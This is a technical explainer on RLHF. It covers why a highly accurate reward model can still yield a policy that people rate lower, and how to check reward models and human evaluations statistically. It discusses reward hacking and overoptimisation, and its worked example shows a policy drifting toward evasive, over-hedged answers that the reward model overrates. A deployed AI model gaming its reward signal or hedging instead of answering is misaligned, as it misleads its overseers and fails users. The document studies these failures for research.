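# Why a reward model with 95% pairwise accuracy can make a language model worse in human evaluation: causes and checks

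## How does a reward model's accuracy connect to how people rate the trained model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, and developers still use it as part of chatbot training.

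Before using a reward model to train a language model, a team usually tests the reward model on comparisons it did not train on. If it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred in 95 of 100 pairs, its pairwise accuracy is 95%. Training a language model on these scores sometimes makes people like its answers less. This can happen because the accuracy test uses a fixed set of answers, while people rate the language model after training has pushed it towards whatever answers score well.

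### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the classic recipe. It starts from a pretrained model, which can only continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained this model to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for all later training, and also the fixed reference model used to measure how far the policy has moved.

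Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Most of these answers came from the supervised model. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so only the reward model scored the answers. Finally, people compared the new model's answers with those of a baseline. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The largest InstructGPT model had a win rate of about 85% against GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built from.

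Training recipes have grown since then. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 trained on about a million fine-tuning examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models, then merge them. Recipes that use a learned reward model for scoring still include the steps above.

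### Scores, accuracy and the training objective

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

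$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is near zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong by a wide margin. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to summaries of Reddit posts and shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

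Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the difference between two scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as correct if its two scores are in the right order, whether the gap is 0.01 or 10, so random guessing gets 50%.

The reinforcement learning stage uses the scores themselves. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average } r(x, y) \; - \; \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

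where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that the policy gives to it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The first term is the proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is what people would think of the answer. The second is the KL penalty. KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Two identical models are 0 nats apart. A policy that always gave one answer, which the reference model gives 1% of the time, would be 4.6 nats away on that prompt. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each nat, and so how far the policy can profitably drift.

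InstructGPT was trained on this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete answer. Another network, the value model, predicts from a partial answer what reward to expect. PPO raises the probability of an answer's tokens (the word fragments that the policy writes one at a time) if the answer turns out better than predicted, and lowers it if the answer turns out worse. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

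Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same scores. It draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any model. Researchers long computed its KL distance as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value. For n = 1,000 the limit is about 6 nats. They also showed that best-of-n can beat the reference model at most n/(n+1) of the time, so best-of-4 wins at most 80% of comparisons, even with a judge who agrees with every score. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in ceiling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it uses far more KL distance than best-of-n, both in reaching the best result and in going past it.

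### One prompt through all the stages

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences among chatbot answers. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The user preferred the second answer. The prompt, answers and preference are real, but the probabilities and scores that follow are invented.

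Suppose that after supervised fine-tuning, the reference model gives the Ramaphosa answer 80% of the time and the Zuma answer 19% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases, it writes a paragraph about how office-holders change and which news sites to consult, without naming anyone.

After training on the pair of short answers, the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer −0.8. The gap of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a person prefers the first, and a loss of 0.13. (With the scores reversed, the loss would have been 2.13.) An accuracy test would count this pair as correct. But the preferred answer differed from the other in two ways, the right name and the note of caution, and this pair doesn't show which one led to the preference. Suppose much of the reward model's score comes from caution, and it gives the evasive paragraph 2.7. No test pair contains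 that paragraph, so its high score doesn't change the measured accuracy.

In the exact solution to the reinforcement learning objective, which Beirami and colleagues also state, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 0.25, the evasive paragraph goes from 1% of answers to 83%, and the Ramaphosa answer falls from 80% to 17%. The average score rises from 0.84 to 2.45, so the training curves look excellent. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 3.4 nats.

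If people comparing the two models' answers rank the right name first, the evasive paragraph second and the wrong name last, and split ties evenly, the trained policy's win rate against the reference model is 26%. With $\beta$ = 1, a policy trained on the same scores would have given the Ramaphosa answer 92% of the time and had a win rate of 56%. Best-of-4 would have picked the Ramaphosa answer 96% of the time, but best-of-200 would have picked the evasive paragraph 87% of the time.

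The example is exaggerated but plausible. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to reward it too.

### Four differences between the two tests

The pairs in an accuracy test usually come from the reference model or a mixture of other models, while the human evaluation rates the trained policy's answers. A measure's agreement with people can differ considerably between the two. Stiennon and colleagues checked this for ROUGE, an automatic measure that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from supervised models, but only about 50%, which is chance, of pairs from the policy trained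 on human feedback. Their reward model agreed with labelers more often on the trained policy's summaries, at 62%.

The prompts may also differ between reward model training and reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, the reward model's prompts came from both labelers and customers, but the reinforcement learning prompts came only from customers. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that PPO gave clearly worse results when the reward model had been trained on a different collection of prompts from the one PPO used.

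Ratings of the trained model also depend on who judges it and by what standard. When OpenAI tested its reward models on labelers whose choices were not in the training data, accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly below the 72.4% for labelers in the training set. The change in instructions arguably mattered more. Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

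The last difference is optimisation, which is probably the hardest to detect from an accuracy figure. The answers in the human evaluation come from a policy trained to score highly on the reward model, whereas the test pairs were not chosen for their high scores. Answers that the reward model overrates may therefore have become common during training. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had people compare their summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher reward model scores went with lower human preference. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall using a large reward model in place of human judges.

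Accuracy is still informative. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the answers it selected. With PPO the correlation was much weaker. Low accuracy went with poor results, but above a middling level extra accuracy made almost no difference, and some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues measured quality on standard tasks such as mathematics and coding, not by human ratings. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) weighted each wrong ranking by the harm it does in training. This measure usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy, though the correlation could still be weak.

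### Six possible causes

When a reward model with 95% accuracy leads to a policy that people like less, there are six usual suspects, here in the order in which it makes sense to examine them:

1. Reward hacking: under the pressure of optimisation, training finds answers that the reward model overrates and makes them common.
2. A stale reward model: the policy now writes answers unlike those the reward model trained on, and the scores are less accurate there, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) demonstrates in a small artificial problem.
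3. Length and format: the reward model gives extra credit for long or heavily formatted answers, so the policy's answers get longer and more decorated without getting better.
4. A weak KL penalty: $\beta$ is too small, or the code computes the penalty wrongly, and the policy drifts too far from the reference model.
5. Gaps in the preference data: the evaluators care about something that the original comparisons did not cover.
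6. Faults in PPO: the value model predicts badly or the updates are too noisy, and training damages the policy even where the scores are right.

Several of these causes can occur in one run, and one can lead to another. For example, a weak penalty lets the policy drift, which makes the reward model stale and therefore easier to hack. In the South African example, the bad result required both a small $\beta$ and a reward model that overrated caution. A team could have prevented it by raising $\beta$ or by collecting enough comparisons in which the evasive paragraph lost.

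## What does 95% pairwise accuracy show, and what does it leave open?

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a second person usually couldn't match human choices on 95% of test pairs. If a reward model does, a team should find out how before relying on the figure.

### The ceiling set by rater disagreement

Many preference datasets hold one person's choice for each pair. Suppose each rater has a probability $q$ of siding with the majority view on a pair. Two raters agree when both side with the majority or both go against it, so their rate of agreement is

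$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \frac{1 + (2q-1)^2}{2}$$

A reward model can do no better than to pick the majority's choice every time, and it then matches a single rater's label with probability $q$. Solving for $q$ gives the highest possible accuracy:

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If raters agree on 75% of pairs, $q$ is 0.854, so even a perfect reward model would score about 85% on single-rater labels. For it to score 95%, raters would have to agree on 90.5% of pairs.

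Both figures assume that all pairs are equally hard. In real data, some pairs are clear and others are close, which lowers the ceiling for a given agreement rate. If raters always agreed on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest, agreement would be 75%, but the ceiling would be 75% too. So 85% is an upper limit, and 90.5% is the least agreement that makes 95% accuracy possible. The formula also assumes that nobody can predict which raters will go against the majority. If one person labelled everything, a reward model could learn that person's tastes and exceed the ceiling. The agreement rate to use would then be how often that person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again.

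The formula is crude, but its prediction was close to the measured figure in one case. In the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that a majority vote of three labelers will match a researcher's choice 78% of the time. The measured figure was 77%.

Most published agreement rates are well below 90.5%. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students and six language models choose between the same pairs of answers to 300 prompts. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal memories. Ten of them repeated some judgements three days later, so that paper's rate measures how often people agreed with themselves.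 The last column applies the formula to each rate.

| Source | Who judged what | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers, summaries | 72% | 83% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers, two summaries from one trained policy | about 65% | 77% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% | 84% |
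| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Other labelers | 77.3% | 87% |
| Jin and colleagues | Students, chatbot answers | 77–80% | 87–89% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Raters, persuasiveness | 56% | 67% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Users, repeating their own choices | 68% | 80% |
| Jin and colleagues | Language models, chatbot answers | 90–96% | 94–98% |

Only the language models agree often enough to make 95% accuracy possible. Reward models tested on human choices score lower still. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. One of the strongest reward models they tested matched 66.6% of the votes, and a committee of language models acting as judges matched 68.6%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 71% to 81% agreement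 with human judgement for three of its reward models on a private test set.

### How a test can produce 95%

The most likely explanation for 95% accuracy is that the test pairs are easy. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open chat models, reports that reward model accuracy was highest where raters had marked one answer "significantly better", and fell gradually as the two answers became more alike. Raters also agreed more often on the more distinct pairs. Accuracy can depend more on the test set than on the reward model. One of the reward models trained for *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 92% on RewardBench 2, 76% on a set of human preferences called HelpSteer3, and 66% on the Chatbot Arena votes. To check for easy pairs, a team can report accuracy separately for each strength of preference and for each combination of models that wrote the answers. Pairs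 in which both answers come from the same model are especially informative, because the reward model can't succeed on them by recognising the better model.

Filtering the test set has a similar effect. Teams often drop ties and weak preferences because those labels are unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 972 judgements from raters and kept 291 pairs after quality checks and the removal of everything except strong preferences. Even on those pairs, the reward model reached only 72.8% accuracy. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), on grammar correction, kept only pairs on which three language models gave the same verdict. Where human annotators reached a consensus, the models' verdicts matched it on 77.4% of the retained pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. Teams can check the effect of filtering by counting the dropped pairs and scoring the reward model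 again with them included. If a team removed 30% of its pairs and the reward model does no better than chance on them, a score of 95% on the filtered set becomes 81.5% on the full set.

AI-written labels make higher accuracy possible because language models agree with each other more often than they agree with people. In Jin and colleagues' data, the models matched individual students on 74% to 90% of pairs, depending on the student and the model. A reward model trained and tested on such labels may be very good at predicting another model's labels. If it matches the AI annotator on 95% of pairs, the annotator matches people on 80%, and the two kinds of error are independent, the reward model matches people on 77%. To measure agreement with people directly, a team needs people to relabel a random sample of the test pairs. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

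Duplicates are the easiest fault to miss. Since one ranking yields many pairs, a random split can put "A beats B" and "B beats C" in the training set and "A beats C" in the test set. Prompts also recur within and between public datasets. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,733 of the 2,985 prompts in the first RewardBench are distinct. A team should keep all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split, remove near-identical prompts, and test on pairs that people labelled after the reward model was finished. Frick and colleagues also recommend fresh votes, because developers may have trained on any public benchmark.

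A reward model can also reach 95% legitimately. Detailed guidelines can help raters agree more often. While *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for safety training, was being built, agreement in quality checks rose over two months from 60–70% to 88–92%, largely because of a new two-stage labelling procedure. Researchers working with Stiennon and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Using majority labels also raises the accuracy a model can reach. If single raters agree 75% of the time and are all equally reliable, a model can match the majority vote of five raters at most 97.5% of the time. A high figure is therefore a reason to ask how the labels were made, and some teams will have a good explanation.

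### What a genuine 95% would guarantee

Suppose the figure survives all these checks. The remaining question is how much damage the wrong 5% can do, and Wen and colleagues work through a case in which the answer is almost none. They treat the proxy reward $r$ as the true reward $r^*$ plus an error $z$:

$$r = r^* + z$$

Both $r^*$ and $z$ follow normal distributions centred on zero, and the error is independent of the true reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $r$ and $r^*$, which is

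$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{r^*}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{r^*}^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

where $\sigma_{r^*}$ and $\sigma_z$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the error. Now take two answers at random. The reward model ranks them correctly if the difference in proxy reward has the same sign as the difference in true reward. These two differences are also normal, with the same correlation $\rho$, and a standard result for normal variables gives the chance that their signs match:

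$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

Wen and colleagues write this as an integral and solve it numerically, which gives the same result. For 95% accuracy, $\arccos \rho$ must be $0.05\pi$, or 9 degrees, so $\rho$ is 0.988.

The correlation $\rho$ also determines how much true reward rises when training raises proxy reward. Among all answers with proxy reward $r$, the average true reward is $\rho^2 r$. At 95% accuracy, $\rho^2$ is about 0.976, so if training raises the average proxy reward by one point, the average true reward rises by about 0.976 points.

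With independent normal noise, lower accuracy means that less of the gain in score is real, but true reward still goes up whenever the score does. At 75% accuracy, $\rho^2$ is 0.5, so half the gain is real. At 60%, about a tenth is. Such noise can waste a training run, but it cannot make the policy worse than its starting point.

If people really like the trained policy less, either the reward model's errors follow a pattern that training can exploit, or the problem comes from outside the reward model, possibly from the evaluation or the training code.

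Errors concentrated on one kind of answer can be very damaging at the same accuracy. Suppose 1 in 40 of the starting model's answers has a flaw that makes people rank it last, while the reward model ranks it first and orders all other answers perfectly. About 4.9% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed answer, and the reward model gets these pairs wrong, so its accuracy is about 95%. Best-of-16 would pick a flawed answer 33% of the time, and best-of-100 would do so 92% of the time. Pairwise accuracy measures only how often the reward model is wrong, so it can't distinguish these errors from equally frequent harmless ones.

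Wen and colleagues saw something like this difference in their experiments. They let one reward model play the part of the humans and selected answers with others. With one such stand-in, true reward barely fell as selection became stronger. With another it fell noticeably for nearly every reward model they tried, including some with similar accuracy. They attribute the falls to Goodhart effects more complex than independent noise. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops working well once people optimise for it.)

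### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

The most systematic test also comes from Wen and colleagues. They held back about 7,000 of 112,400 preference pairs for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest, each starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Before each training run, they flipped a different share of the labels at random. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. They optimised the same Llama model against each reward model, using best-of-n with n up to 1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold reward model directly.

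Policies tended to do better when their reward models were more accurate. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could perform quite differently. The experiment may also overstate how well accuracy predicts policy performance, since randomly flipped labels are closer to independent noise than most faults in real preference data. When Wen and colleagues varied which part of the data each reward model trained on, the correlation for best-of-n was considerably lower than when they varied the size of the model.

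Some research suggests that higher accuracy can even hurt. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions. They used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, saved at different points in training, and got the best policies from those with moderate accuracy. This is weak evidence about a 95% reward model. The reward models' accuracies ranged from 44% to 77%, so even the most accurate would be ordinary elsewhere. Three other reward models, rather than people, scored the results. Their accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than the best of the models being tested, so a policy could have scored lower because of their errors. The study also covers only one dataset and one type of reward model. A less accurate reward model can still train a better policy, for instance if it has higher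 reward variance, meaning that its scores spread more widely over the policy's answers to one prompt.

Accuracy looks better when it is checked against human votes. Frick and colleagues had nine well-regarded reward models each score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's scores to build a set of preferred and rejected answers, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers during training. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days. Four of the nine trained models finished slightly below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error.

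Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted this ranking better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by the categories of prompt (such as coding or mathematics) where it was weakest, instead of by its average. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain, which an average would hide. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ranking among these reward models. So accuracy was useful when the test pairs resembled what users would later judge. With only nine models, though, none of these correlations is precise. DPO also gives a policy fewer chances than PPO to find answers that the reward model overrates, and Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy was a poor predictor of results with PPO.

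Lai and colleagues report the clearest case of two equally accurate reward models producing opposite results. They studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

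Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward models' written reasoning. In one of their examples, a user's presentation went terribly. The reward model chooses the better answer, which offers sympathy, but gives as its reason that the answer has a bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. They then defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which both the choice and the reasons are right. Across their reward models, plain accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained policy, compared with 0.95 for the fidelity score. The other two benchmarks gave similar results.

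The gap is probably smaller than those numbers suggest. The comparison covered only a few reward models, and their HelpSteer3 accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. Google's Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. Standard benchmarks measured the outcome, with no human ratings. Still, the explanation makes sense. A reward model that chooses the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points will reward bullet points wherever they appear during training. Training a reward model only to choose correctly can make this worse. Such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices with wrong reasons from 40% to 47%. Reward models that output only a score leave no reasoning to inspect, so a team has to choose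 test pairs that expose such faults.

### Better measurements

A better test should use the prompts that the policy will train on. As Wen and colleagues rewrote more of their test prompts, accuracy predicted PPO results less and less well. Taking the test answers from the policy before training made no consistent difference, but that doesn't settle whether answers from a partly trained policy would help.

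Several answers per prompt give a somewhat better measurement than two. Five answers to the same prompt make ten pairs. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, using more answers raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, and the best alternative measure of ranking quality reached only 0.69. When they held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra answers still helped predict best-of-n results but did not significantly improve predictions of PPO results.

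Testing on hard pairs shows more directly what an easy test misses. Frick and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt from one model, on tasks where a program can check correctness, and discarded prompts that the model nearly always got right or wrong. They then tested how often reward models picked the correct answer from pairs of that model's answers. The best reward model averaged 69%. When the test uses human preferences instead, pairs this close need several raters each, because accuracy measured against a single rater's label may peak below 80%.

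A team can use the same 32 answers to test the reward model under a small amount of optimisation. The team has the reward model choose the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32 answers, and plots the true quality of the chosen answers. If the curve rises and then falls, the reward model is overrating some answers that appear only in larger samples. Frick and colleagues saw this with many reward models on a set of coding problems. A curve that keeps rising is less conclusive, because best-of-32 is at most 2.5 nats from the starting model, while the two main PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended 14 and 18 nats away.

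Calibration is another candidate. A reward model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration on RewardBench 2 correlates strongly but imperfectly with accuracy, so it may capture something accuracy misses. The paper didn't test whether calibration predicts the result of training. Wen and colleagues did, and found a correlation of only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

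Accuracy among the best answers looks more useful for PPO. Wen and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a top answer with a middling one, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further and the reward model then has to rank mostly good answers. A team has no gold reward model, but it can approximate this test by drawing a few dozen answers per prompt and asking people to compare the highest-scoring ones with some from the middle. If people don't prefer the high scorers, the reward model is unreliable on the kind of answers the policy will mostly produce during PPO, even if it is accurate on the original pairs.

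## Is the drop real, and did the reward model, the training or the evaluation cause it?

Suppose raters compare a trained policy with its starting model 400 times and prefer the trained policy 46% of the time. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one in nine evaluations, so a team should rule out chance before looking for a fault.

### Sampling error

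If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of a win rate $w$ over $n$ of them is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{400}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 41.1% to 50.9%, so it includes 50%.

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), Lee gives a formula for planning such evaluations. Let $\delta$ be the true win rate's distance from 50%, and let power be the chance that the evaluation detects a difference of that size. The number of comparisons needed is about

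$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms and each $z$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. For a 4-point drop, 5% false alarms and 80% power, this is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 / (4 \times 0.04^2)$, or about 1,230 comparisons. For 90% power it is about 1,640.

With 400 comparisons, a team would detect a true 4-point drop 36% of the time. Whenever it did detect the drop, it would overestimate it, because only win rates below about 45.1% are significant with that many comparisons. Lee stresses that a non-significant result from such a small evaluation doesn't show that two models are equal.

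*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design for human evaluations at a large language-processing conference in 2019 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. In that design, three workers rated each of 100 items. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate the effect size. But with 50 comparisons the standard error is 7 percentage points, so a pilot of that size can detect a very large drop but can't distinguish a 4-point drop from none.

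### Repeated prompts and repeated raters

Four people judging the same 100 pairs of answers produce 400 judgements, but these carry less information than judgements of 400 different pairs. With $m$ judgements per pair and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the variance of the win rate is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the judgements were independent. Near an even win rate, $\rho = 2a - 1$, where $a$ is how often two raters agree. If they agree 75% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the variance is 2.5 times as large, so the 400 judgements give the same precision as 160 independent ones. The standard error is then about 4 percentage points.

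Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in automatic benchmarks with several questions about one passage. On one, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. Lee found almost no such inflation in Chatbot Arena votes, but that finding doesn't carry over to an evaluation that reuses prompts, because nearly every Chatbot Arena vote on a given pair of models came from a different prompt.

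Significance tests can also give false alarms if some raters consistently favour one model. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated evaluations of equally good summarisers, with three judgements for each of 100 documents. Standard tests gave false alarms at up to eight times the intended 5% rate, and having few raters made the problem worse. Steen and Markert recommend using many raters, collecting one judgement per item, and analysing the results with mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between raters and between documents separately. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise found that tracking individual raters raised p-values and the number of judgements needed.

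A rougher check is to treat each rater's win rate as one observation. Suppose four raters, with 100 comparisons each, prefer the trained policy 35%, 45%, 50% and 54% of the time. The average is 46%, but the 95% interval runs from 33% to 59%.

Using AI judges doesn't remove the problem, since their verdicts vary with the judge model and the wording of its instructions. In two applications, on safety and ideology, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

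### Ties and answer order

The way ties are counted can make a drop look large. Suppose 400 comparisons give 147 wins for the trained policy, 173 losses and 80 ties. Dropping the ties gives a win rate of 45.9%, and counting each tie as half a win gives 46.8%. Either way, the result is about 1.5 standard errors below 50%. But dividing wins by all 400 comparisons gives 36.8%, which looks like a large drop if someone compares it with 50%.

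Ties also increase the number of comparisons a team needs, because Lee's formula counts only decisive judgements. Among closely matched models in Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 21%. At that rate, a team needs about 1,550 comparisons to get 1,230 decisive ones.

The order in which raters see the answers can also affect the win rate. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. If order caused all of that difference, a model whose answers always came first would win 46.7% of decisive comparisons against an equally good model, which is close to the 46% in the example. The effect of order may be smaller, because Wang and colleagues suspect that stronger models wrote more of the second answers. Randomising the order removes this bias from the overall win rate, and reporting the win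 rate separately for each position shows how large the bias is.

### Worse than which model?

A win rate below 50% against the starting model means training made the model worse overall. If the final policy beats the starting model but loses to an earlier checkpoint, training improved the model and then undid part of the gain. A loss to the team's previous product may not be due to reinforcement learning, because the new starting model may already have been worse than that product.

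Comparing the final policy with the best earlier checkpoint can show a drop that isn't real. Suppose a team tests ten equally good checkpoints, each on its own 400 comparisons. By luck alone, the best will score about 3.8 points above their average, so a later policy of the same quality will seem to have dropped by nearly 4 points. The team should compare the chosen checkpoint with the final policy again on fresh prompts.

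Direct comparison is also more precise than measuring both models against a third. The difference between two win rates, each from 400 comparisons, has a standard error of 3.5 points. Using the same prompts for both models reduces this to 2.5 points if their results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, according to Miller's formula for paired differences. Both models should also use the sampling settings that users will get. Miller warns against lowering the temperature (the randomness of a model's word choice) just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

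### Replacing PPO with best-of-n

Once the drop is clearly real, a team can look for the cause by replacing one part of the process at a time. Best-of-n is a useful control for PPO because it uses the same reward model but has no value model or gradient updates that could go wrong.

The formula for its KL distance, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, has a short derivation. Rank the reference model's possible answers to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. For ordinary answers, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that density:

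$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The derivation assumes that no single answer has a substantial probability. Beirami and colleagues show how far off the formula can otherwise be. With only two possible answers, equally likely, the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.2 nats for n = 64.

The last column of this table shows how much best-of-n raises the average score if scores follow a normal distribution.

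| n | KL distance, at most | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.0 standard deviation |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 3.2 standard deviations |

A fair comparison needs best-of-n and PPO to reach the same average proxy reward. The team scores the PPO policy's answers to a set of prompts, then finds the n at which best-of-n gets the same average on those prompts. It should use the reward model's raw scores, since the rewards in training logs sometimes include the KL penalty. One batch of N answers per prompt is enough to estimate the average for every n up to N. If n of the N answers are picked at random, the best pick is the answer with the i-th lowest score in the batch with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$. If best-of-n can't reach the final PPO policy's reward, the team can use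 an earlier PPO checkpoint instead.

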